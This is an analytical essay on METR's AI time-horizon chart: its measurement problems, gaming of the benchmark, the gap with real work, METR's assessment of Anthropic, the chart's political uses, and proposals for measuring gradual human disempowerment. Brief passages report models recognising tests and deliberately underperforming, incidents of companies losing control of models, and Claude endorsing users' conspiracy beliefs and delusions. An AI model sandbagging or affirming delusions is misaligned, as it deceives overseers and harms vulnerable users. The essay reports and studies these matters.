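All of these results are within the 95% confidence interval that Cotra gives for the model, 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates its intervals by repeated random sampling, as ZSL does for the Living Planet Index. METR samples tasks and attempts, so its intervals mostly reflect the small number of tasks, which Barry considers the largest source of uncertainty. Most of the alternatives he tried reduced the best models' 50% horizons, so the published figures for 2026 are more likely too high than too low.

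METR also found a mistake in its own software. Until March 2026, a small penalty for steep curves made its estimates of recent models' horizons up to about 20% too high.

The obvious remedy for saturation is to add longer tasks, but timing them takes a lot of skilled work. If four people each spend 40 hours on a task, timing it takes 160 hours. Thirty such tasks would take 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. A reply to the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* adds that most tasks taking over 16 hours are not fully self-contained. People doing a month of real work talk to colleagues, wait for decisions and change their plans. If METR removes all of that to make a task easy to mark, the task is less like the work it is meant to represent. Leaving it in means deciding how much help the AI model should get from a manager, a question Kwa admits has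 no right answer yet.

#### Other kinds of work

A model's horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. When METR measured horizons in other fields, those in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen and using its programs. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which can handle two-hour programming tasks, has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee.

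The measure works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that this link was weak for questions about videos, and a 2026 study that found it was weak across a broad range of paid work. Kwa mentions that when OpenAI tested models on a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price showed no relation to a model's chance of success, even though expensive jobs presumably take longer.

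METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, which suggests that fields differ mostly in the length of their time horizons rather than in how fast those horizons grow. A 40- to 100-fold gap between two fields is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If both horizons doubled every seven months, the field with the shorter one would be three to four years behind. If they doubled every 3.6 months, it would be less than two years behind.

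### What could change the doubling time

The doubling time has proved more reliable than the horizons of individual models. In the November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler accounted for uncertainty in the human times, including those based on few attempts and those that nobody had measured. An error in all the human times as large as the typical difference between two people could make a given model's horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

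If METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger testers, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether this happened with the public data and has asked METR for more data.

Kwa makes a similar point about the range of task lengths. The longest of METR's tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a range of 13.3 doublings. If METR overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two but got the shortest right, the real range would be 12.3 doublings, and a doubling time measured as seven months would really be about 7.6 months.

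The estimate of the recent acceleration is more vulnerable to this error. The longest horizon went from about one hour in February 2025 to about 12 hours a year later, or 3.6 doublings at 3.3 months each. The same twofold error would reduce this to 2.6 doublings at 4.6 months each. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with noticing this. Because METR has human times for so few of its long tasks, it could be misjudging how much progress has sped up.

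#### Training for the test

AI companies could also distort the trend by training models on the kinds of tasks METR uses. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post by shash42, points out that the best models of that year had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. METR had published the topic of each one. Several were cybersecurity contests, so a company that trained its models on such contests could raise their measured horizons, perhaps without intending to. This would steepen the trend, because it would inflate the horizons of new models but not those of GPT-2 and GPT-4.

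A reader replied that the trend went back six years and that other sets of tasks also showed exponential growth. Barry's comparison of public and private tasks is also somewhat reassuring. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and for most models, leaving these out changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, mainly because it did very well on four public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

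This comparison could reveal that a model had memorised the published tasks, but not that a company had trained it on thousands of similar ones, since that training would help on the private tasks too. Kwa accepts that this is a basic difficulty. A company can train a model on any task that a computer can mark, so METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the companies' own training material to avoid overestimating models.

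#### Tasks of two to thirty minutes

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal distances on the chart represent equal progress. METR assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve that could bend to fit the data. The resulting curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI than shorter ones.

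A small improvement could therefore move a model through this region. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. The flexible curve better predicted results on tasks it had not been fitted to, and most of the gain came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. The curve made little difference for the most capable models.

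Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into hours, the rescaled results almost exactly matched METR's chart. In their view, METR may be measuring ability quite well, even where it gets the number of hours wrong. They worry mainly about longer tasks, because the near-straight relationship may not continue past 30 hours. If there were another flat region among tasks that take weeks, the horizon would shoot up there without a matching jump in ability, while a steep region would make progress appear to slow.

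Lewis (2026) objects more generally, in *General capability*, that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of a temperature scale. One degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but no one has shown that going from a time horizon of one hour to two is the same gain in ability as going from ten hours to twenty. This is a good reason to describe the time horizon, rather than AI capability in general, as growing exponentially.

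#### Extending the line

Even a well-measured past trend is consistent with several different futures. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the statistician Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable trends to METR's data. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Kwa gives an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that assumes each doubling may be easier or harder than the one before. Changing this assumption alone can move the group's forecast date for fully automated programming anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

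### The gap with real work

Data from inside AI companies poses the most serious challenge to the chart as a guide to real work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. Naam (2026) found in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's.

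Naam derived the longer horizons in this comparison from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. METR did not measure them. He also discusses the objection that some of the employees' requests may have been impossible, in which case no model could have reached a high success rate. But the direction of the gap fits METR's earlier findings that models did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic marking.

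If real work and METR's tasks improved at the same speed, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months at the latest pace. Naam argues that real work improves more slowly, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much less between June and October than the chart implies. If so, the chart's slope, as well as its level, would be a poor guide to real work. But four months is a short record, and employees may give AI harder jobs as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

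## Whether the chart can do for AI what the Keeling curve did for climate

In February 2026 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt compared METR's chart with the Keeling curve. Steinhardt runs Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems. He made the comparison while advising technically skilled people who want to influence how society manages AI. He thinks they would achieve most by building technology that makes AI easier to measure or oversight cheaper. He says public measurement can help in three ways.

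| What measurement does | Example from another field | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orients strategy, by showing what is happening and how fast | Records of carbon dioxide and global temperature | METR's time horizons, which already exist |
| Shifts incentives, by showing who is responsible | Satellite images of methane leaks | Public scores for how often models deceive or flatter users, mostly still missing |
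| Enables governance, by giving rules something to enforce | Test rigs that measure a car's fuel use the same way every time | Standard safety tests and reliable accounting of training compute, also mostly missing |

Steinhardt makes a modest claim for the chart, using it only as an example of how to orient strategy. He argues that systems able to do a week's work unsupervised would pose very different problems from systems limited to minutes, so it helps to know when to expect them. Nine months later, METR reported that models could finish tasks of about that length.

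Steinhardt has better evidence from methane than from carbon dioxide that measurement changes behaviour. Satellite images show whose equipment is leaking methane, and operators now repair major leaks within days of detection. He overstates the Keeling curve's part when he calls the carbon dioxide and temperature records the foundation of modern climate policy, since governments had much other evidence by the time they signed a climate treaty.

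The chart can do as much for AI as the Keeling curve did for climate only if the time horizon rises with the danger and METR can keep measuring it. People also have to read the chart roughly correctly, and those who do have to become more cautious.

### Ability and danger

Carbon dioxide warms the planet whoever emits it, so a higher level is always worse. Steinhardt concedes that it is less obvious what to measure for AI. A time horizon measures an ability, and the resulting harm depends on who uses the model, what they let it control and how well its safeguards work. Some harms require very little of this ability. A chatbot can reinforce a user's delusions without being able to complete an hour-long programming task.

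The most advanced models can also be highly capable without being highly dangerous. Anthropic has set itself an early warning threshold for the risk that AI will speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed it, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

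The chart isn't a direct guide to how useful AI is either. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times article about METR, describes a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Software developers estimated that AI tools made them about 20% faster, but the tools made them 19% slower. The time horizon was growing quickly that year, and nobody could have inferred the slowdown from it. A follow-up in early 2026 estimated a speedup of about 20%.

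Thomas Kwa explains in a January 2026 note for METR that doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work a company can automate. Even if people have to step in half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. To calculate the time saved, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing parts of the job themselves.

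The route to danger that METR's staff discuss most is the automation of AI research. If models could do all of this research, each generation might build a better one until AI far surpassed human intelligence, a scenario known as an intelligence explosion. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the Times that 2026 was the first year in which full automation of AI research felt possible within the year. METR's researchers know the chart better than anyone, but when the reporter asked them for the chance that an intelligence explosion would start in 2026, their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%.

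The Keeling curve doesn't measure harm either, but scientists already knew the basic physics linking carbon dioxide to warming when Keeling began. Researchers don't yet know how the time horizon relates to outcomes such as the speed of AI research or the chance that an automated cyberattack succeeds. The time horizon could become a better warning if they found out.

### Keeping the record going

An infrared analyser can measure 430 ppm of carbon dioxide as easily as 315, given the right reference gases, but METR's tasks become less useful for measurement as models improve. According to Kwa, METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. Suppose a new suite can measure horizons up to ten times as long as today's best. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so the suite would last 23 months if the horizon doubled every seven months, but 12 months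 if it doubled every 3.6 months, the latest pace. The next suite would then need tasks ten times longer again. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the full title of their November update, which describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

The chart also has gaps. METR doesn't have the staff to test all of the most capable models, and it warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of them. Before the November update, the missing models included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. A few missing models matter less for the trend than for comparisons between companies, but if the most capable model is missing, the chart could fail to show a sudden jump.

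METR adds a model to the chart only once it is public, and companies have stronger ones that they haven't released. This may have hidden some of the recent acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses data from a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. With Anthropic's internal models included, one can no longer argue, as one could from public models alone, that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

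A further difficulty is that AI models may behave differently when tested, whereas carbon dioxide absorbs the same amount of infrared light whether or not anyone is measuring it. According to The Star, some models can recognise that they are being tested, and researchers have shown that some can deliberately underperform.

#### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's most direct attempt to find out whether AI is speeding up AI research didn't rely on the chart. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. They looked at test results for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and surveys of employees, and they interviewed about 15 people (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

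They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. They tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, the company would be improving its models at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without that assistance.

The doubling itself is uncertain, whatever caused it. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the tests, and the figure fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. The lowest estimate would mean that the pace had barely changed. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI has improved most.

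METR says it has stronger evidence that it can't publish. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also cautions that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers shouldn't assume that the full version would settle the matter.

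A committee of British MPs asked for that full version. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White explained that the missing material is commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), objected the same day in a reply with the same title, saying that commercial sensitivity justified not publishing the material, but not keeping it from a committee that would treat it as confidential. Byrne asked for a copy by 11 December and said Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

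Anyone with the right instrument can sample the air, which is how Scripps and NOAA came to check each other's readings. METR is fairly independent financially, since its money comes mainly from philanthropists and AI companies give it only free computing credits, but it still needs a company's permission to look inside it for an assessment like this one.

Steinhardt foresaw the conflict between openness and trade secrets. He suggests secure computing environments in which auditors could analyse a company's data without taking it away, and cryptographic methods of proving facts about how a model was trained without revealing the details. These might persuade companies to let more auditors in. METR had already seen the evidence at Anthropic, so a second, independent team with the same access would have added the most. Naam wants companies to publish more of their data themselves. He credits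 OpenAI with setting the standard and calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

### What readers take from it

The chart is famous among people who follow AI. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, told the Times that it had reached audiences well beyond Silicon Valley. The Times reported that no other AI data has captured as much public attention, but the chart's readers it describes in detail are AI researchers, investors and industry watchers. The article therefore gives little evidence of how many people in other lines of work have seen the chart.

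Many people who have seen the chart misread it. MIT Technology Review called it the most misunderstood graph in AI, and METR's Sydney Von Arx told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph". *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026) lists as its first myth that the chart measures AI's ability to take over all human jobs. Thompson also proposes a variant of Goodhart's law, that a measure loses precision as it becomes a meme.

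His own article shows how slowly corrections can spread. On 17 March he repeated METR's February announcement that a new Anthropic model could do tasks that take people more than 14 hours, although METR had corrected its method two weeks before his article, lowering the figure to about 12 hours.

Even careful accounts leave out the qualifications. The Times article, which discusses misreadings, says that the length of task AI could complete "reliably" was doubling, although the main figure is for tasks that models fail half the time. In a Senate speech on 25 February, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), Bernie Sanders said that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling roughly every seven months. He didn't mention the 50% success rate or that the tasks were mostly in software. He also gave the long-run doubling time, which is longer than the one METR had reported in January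 for models released since 2023. The simplified version therefore exaggerated what the models could do and understated how fast they were improving.

The logarithmic axis can also confuse readers. Steady doubling looks explosive only on a linear axis, but a reader of one critical article commented that the chart's scale makes steady progress look explosive and that a linear axis would show only gradual gains.

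Two critics of METR's original paper, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, do not blame it for the worst exaggerations. They note in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) that the paper never claimed its findings applied to tasks in general. People on social media made that claim. Journalists did much the same with the Living Planet Index, whose compilers had also explained what their figure meant.

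#### Marcus on reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus returned to the chart in May 2026, after METR added Claude Mythos Preview and alarmed posts spread on social media. His main objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* is that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that unreliability has always been the main problem with this kind of AI. Some people worried that Mythos had "broken" the chart by solving nearly everything in the suite. Marcus replied that plenty of room remained if the chart required 80% success, and more if it required 95%.

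Marcus is right that the 50% horizon doesn't show when a company could leave a model unsupervised, but a stricter standard may add only a short delay. METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. In the original study the 80% horizon was about a fifth as long, a gap of about 2.3 doublings. At the latest pace, models would reach a given task length with 80% success about eight months after reaching it with 50%. METR expects horizons at even higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but nobody has measured them, so Marcus's objection is hardest to answer for work where one failure in a hundred is too many.

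Marcus also warns against extending the line indefinitely, noting that a baby who doubles in weight in four months won't weigh a trillion pounds by college. He quotes a joke that time horizons will one day be 580 times the age of the universe. Reaching that from 16 hours would take about 52 doublings, or less than 16 years at the latest pace, so the growth must slow before then. It isn't clear when, and the growth hadn't slowed by November. METR rejected a curve that levels off because, with no slowdown yet in the data, small changes in the early figures would produce very different ceilings.

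### Alarm and ambition

Sanders is the clearest example of a politician using the chart to argue for caution. After citing it in February, he told the Senate he would introduce a ban on new AI data centres to "give democracy a chance to catch up". A month later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill. His office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presents it as a reasonable pause for the safety of humanity.

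Crediting the chart with the bill would overstate its influence. Sanders gave METR's finding one sentence in a long speech and spent far more of it on lost jobs, the wealth of the people funding AI, children's friendships with chatbots, and electricity. He also said the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had told him there was a real chance of humans losing control.

By August, Sanders was relying on other evidence when he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand a pause. Berkemeyer reports in *Bernie Sanders Demands Companies 'Pause AI Development' 'In The Interest Of Humanity'* that he pointed to recent incidents in which companies had lost control of models, and to researchers' use of AI to create new viruses. Sanders also quoted the companies' own promises to stop under certain conditions, including Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures.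 It is easier to blame a particular company for an incident or a broken promise than for a rising trend.

In September, Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek one. The same day, OpenAI released Astra, the model that METR later found could finish week-long tasks.

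AI companies and their investors draw the opposite lesson from the chart. The Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the longest horizon, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, partly in the hope of keeping the line rising. The reporter thinks it only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart is holding up the world's stock markets. That is only an impression, and investors have other reasons to buy, such as the companies' growing sales. But there is real interest in high scores, even when the differences are meaningless. Kwa sees little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

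The comparison with the Keeling curve is weakest here, because an AI company can use a record time horizon to promote its product, while no oil company would advertise its contribution to a record carbon dioxide level. Like the trafficking ratings, the chart grades named organisations and they respond to it, but they do so by making their models more capable. Steinhardt has noticed the same effect on a popular chatbot leaderboard, where companies compete for the top places and feature their rankings in announcements. He would like to use this effect to reduce deception and similar faults, by publishing scores that companies would want to lower.

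The effects of METR's assessment of Anthropic are easier to trace than the chart's. The British committee wrote to the company about three weeks after METR published the assessment. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full evidence. The letter and the proposal are both attempts to get information, and no one has yet slowed down because of them. According to White's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to pace their work because the industry was speeding up. He did so before METR published its findings, so the company was presumably reacting to its own observations.

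### The best case on each side

The best argument for the chart is that it has changed what a well-informed person should expect. METR's 2025 paper extended the long-run trend and predicted that AI would reach a time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, in 2030. Models can now finish tasks of about a working week, or 40 hours. A month is just over four times as long, so it is about two doublings away, and

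2.06 doublings × 3.6 months ≈ 7.4 months.

If the pace holds, a time horizon of one month would arrive around the middle of 2027. A government that had planned for 2030 would have three fewer years to prepare than it expected, and it couldn't have learned this from using a chatbot now and then. Even a large measurement error would change the date little. If the current horizon were really 20 hours, the date would move by only 3.6 months. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the team hadn't expected such a clear trend. Few other measures of AI progress have a unit that people can relate to their own work.

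The best argument against the comparison is that the chart lends precision to a story many of its readers already believe. Nathan Witkin, writing in Transformer, takes the chart's popularity as a sign that flawed research can win over even experts if it gives "a sheen of rigor to a widely accepted narrative". Optimists see general AI arriving on schedule and pessimists see catastrophe approaching, though the chart measures neither. It also gives companies a target that rewards them for going faster. On this view, the chart's fame does harm because it draws attention to the tasks that are easiest to score and away from AI's effects on people.

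Witkin's argument is weaker against the trend than against individual scores, and Steinhardt's case depends on the trend. The chart seems to orient people who have learned to read it. The objection about incentives is harder to answer, because companies would want high scores just as much if the tasks or the statistics were better.

Steinhardt thinks cheap wind and solar power, rather than measurement, have probably done the most to reduce emissions. Once costs had fallen far enough, clean energy became the default and the market drove further research. The AI equivalent would be oversight so cheap that companies carried it out routinely. When he wrote, METR often spent months of staff time on a single set of tests.

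## Measuring human disempowerment with an index

Even a perfect record of what AI models can do would not show how much influence people still have. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose nearly all their influence without any AI system seizing power. Companies, governments and individuals would hand over tasks one by one because AI did them better or more cheaply. People would be disempowered once they could no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. The paper calls for researchers to estimate how far this has gone, and there are now several proposals for doing so.

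### Why institutions serve people

People deliberately steer economies, cultures and states by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' need for people matters at least as much, though it is less visible. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. A company needs staff, and customers with wages to spend. If AI did the work, that need would fade, and with it much of the reason to treat people well. We have never seen a society without this need, so its importance is easy to miss.

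The closest example is the "rentier state", a country whose government gets its revenue from oil or similar sources instead of taxing its citizens. Such governments depend less on the public and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if states come to depend on taxes from AI companies' profits. The example isn't conclusive, because Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still thoroughly democratic, though it was a democracy before it found oil.

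If a government paid everyone an income out of AI profits, people might live well, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people are richer than before but control less and less of what happens. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs even in a wealthy economy.

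*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption. The scenarios depend heavily on that assumption, because institutions would still need people if progress stopped before AI could replace most workers.

If the scenario is right, many people might not notice it happening. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, thinks they would be least likely to notice it in culture. People can tell when they have lost a job, but culture shapes what they want, so someone whose values had shifted under AI's influence would judge the change by the new values.

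### What to measure

Kulveit and colleagues list measures for each of the three systems they discuss.

| System | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; AI's own share of GDP; the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI; the amount AI spends without supervision |
| Culture | The share of popular content made mainly by people; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; how well AI can persuade people or move them emotionally |
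| State | How complex laws are; the part AI plays in courts, policymaking and security forces; how far democratic processes still affect results |

They also want to track how a change in one system affects the others, for example through lobbying. But they leave open how to tell AI that helps people do more from AI that takes over their influence, and most of the measures in the table don't distinguish the two.

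*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, objects to existing proposals mainly because people can hand tasks to AI without necessarily losing power that matters. If everyone used AI to write all their code, for example, they might not be disempowered, and many would think they had gained power.

Ana and Ben are invented claims officers at an insurance company who use the same AI model, and all the figures in this example are invented too. Ana reads each file, forms a view and compares it with the AI's recommendation. The AI saves her hours of typing, and she spends that time on the hard cases. Ben presses "approve", and rejects a few recommendations at random to seem attentive.

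| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handled with AI each week | 200 | 200 |
| AI recommendations approved | 97% | 97% |
| Deliberate errors caught, out of 50 | 43 | 4 |
| Claims handled correctly without AI, out of 50 | 46 | 21 |

An employer's records would normally contain only the first two rows, which are the same for Ana and Ben. A measure that gives them the same score shows only how much people use AI.

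### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of income, the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits, has a much longer record than the other candidates. The latest US figure, for the second quarter of 2026, is 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The share was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*).

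The decline in the US labor share began too early to fit the AI-driven trend that Kulveit and colleagues worry about, though it looks similar. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech in which Barr, a Federal Reserve official, dated the start of the decline to 2001, two decades before ChatGPT. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, interviewed for Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), thinks the productivity gains behind the latest figures largely predate the AI boom and attributes them to ordinary automation, cautious hiring and investment.

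The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to any technology. It equals

labour cost per unit of output ÷ price per unit of output.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.6% in the second quarter of 2026 and productivity rose at 1.4%, so labour cost per unit of output rose at 1.2%. Labour's share fell because prices rose faster than that during a period of oil-driven inflation. The choice of data series also matters. Kulveit and colleagues used data for the whole economy and described labour's share of US GDP as remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century.

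A fall in labour's share could be good for workers, even if AI clearly caused it. Suppose a worker produces goods worth $100 an hour and earns $60. With AI she produces $200 worth and earns $90. Labour's share has dropped from 60% to 45%, but her pay has risen by half. Whether she has lost power depends on whether influence comes from how much people have or from their share of the total. Kulveit and colleagues would emphasise the share, because people would have to compete with much richer AI-run businesses for land, energy and political attention.

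People could also make up for lost wages by owning shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would protect them for long, and cite the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Labour's share might also be a late warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise while automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. The measure also doesn't distinguish between Ana and Ben, because they earn the same salary.

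### Who makes the decisions

The share of important decisions that AI makes seems to measure human disempowerment more directly, but it is much harder to calculate. Someone has to choose which decisions are important, and whether a merger counts as one decision or as much as ten thousand loan applications. They also have to determine who made each decision. If an AI model scores a loan application and a bank clerk confirms the result, the bank can truthfully record a human decision.

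In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note that there are no widely accepted measures of this erosion. They propose looking at who could settle a decision rather than who signed it. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a decision if they agree. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux would track the size, membership and distribution of minimal coalitions.

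In a committee of five that decides by majority vote, for example, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. Now suppose AI systems take over some of the seats.

| Seats held by AI | Human share of votes | Minimal coalitions with only humans | Minimal coalitions with only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 40% | 0 | 1 |

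Each seat that goes to an AI lowers the human share of votes by the same amount, but the first AI seat eliminates six of the ten all-human coalitions, and the third leaves people unable to decide anything by themselves. Counting votes would make this look like steady change. Moon and Boudreaux's model ends with a single minimal coalition that settles every question.

AI can also gain influence without holding a seat. When a model cuts 400 job applicants to a shortlist of five for a panel of people, the panel makes the final choice, but the model has already rejected 395 applicants. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control, and a record of the panel's votes would not show it.

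Formal authority doesn't distinguish the claims officers either, since each has the final say on 200 claims a week. If a company automated Ben's job, it would formally hand over 200 decisions a week, but hardly any in practice.

### Overrides and planted errors

Employers can easily record how often people reject AI recommendations, but it is hard to know what a low rate means. Leaving aside cases where someone rejects good advice,

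override rate = share of recommendations that are wrong × share of wrong ones that people catch.

If people override an AI model less often over time, the model could be improving or supervision could be getting worse. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and people catch 80% of its errors, so they override it in 8% of cases. If the model improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, and people still catch 80% of its errors, the override rate falls to 0.8%. The rate would also fall to 0.8% if the model stayed the same and people became so careless that they caught only 8% of its errors.

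The forum post suggests measuring the second factor directly by sending people recommendations they should reject and checking whether they do. Airports already test their staff in a similar way, with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of bags. An insurer could add known errors to the officers' queues and withdraw them before paying anyone. If each officer received 50 errors, chance could not plausibly explain the difference between Ana's 43 and Ben's 4.

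Of the candidates, this one best answers the main objection, because it tests whether people exercise judgement however much they use AI. A similar test would have people do some of the work without AI. *I started with a workplace question*, an account of a survey about reliance on AI at work, concludes that people's own descriptions can't prove they have become dependent. It calls for experiments that follow people over time and test whether they can still challenge an AI's output or finish a task alone.

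Planted errors have limits too. A reader of the forum post objected that they are likely to resemble the mistakes an organisation already expects, and that supervision often fails for institutional reasons, as when someone spots a problem but keeps quiet because of legal liability, or reports it to managers who take months to respond. Staff who know about the test may start looking for the planted errors, an example of Goodhart's law. The method also requires someone who knows the right answer. As AI takes on work that nobody can check, fewer people will be able to write a convincing error and be sure that it is wrong.

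The results would also be weak evidence of power outside the job. Ana can catch every bad recommendation and still have no say in which claims her company covers.

### Disempowering conversations

The largest study of actual behaviour comes from the AI company Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from about a week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

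The researchers studied situational disempowerment, which they define as having false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't really one's own, or acting against one's values. They usually couldn't see a user's values or what the user did afterwards, so they mostly rated the potential for each of these. A conversation had severe potential to distort reality if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. A typical case involving actions was a user who asked what to text a romantic partner, received a complete script with instructions on when to send it, and came back for the next message.

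A small version of Claude first removed conversations with no obvious relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger version rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

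| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or actions | Each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or 1 in 5,600 |
| User severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |

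These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. The rate also depends on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software, which made up around 40% of all conversations. The overall rate could therefore fall simply because more programmers signed up.

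Signs of actual harm included users cutting off relationships because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and users sending messages it had drafted and then writing things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound, because people who regret taking advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

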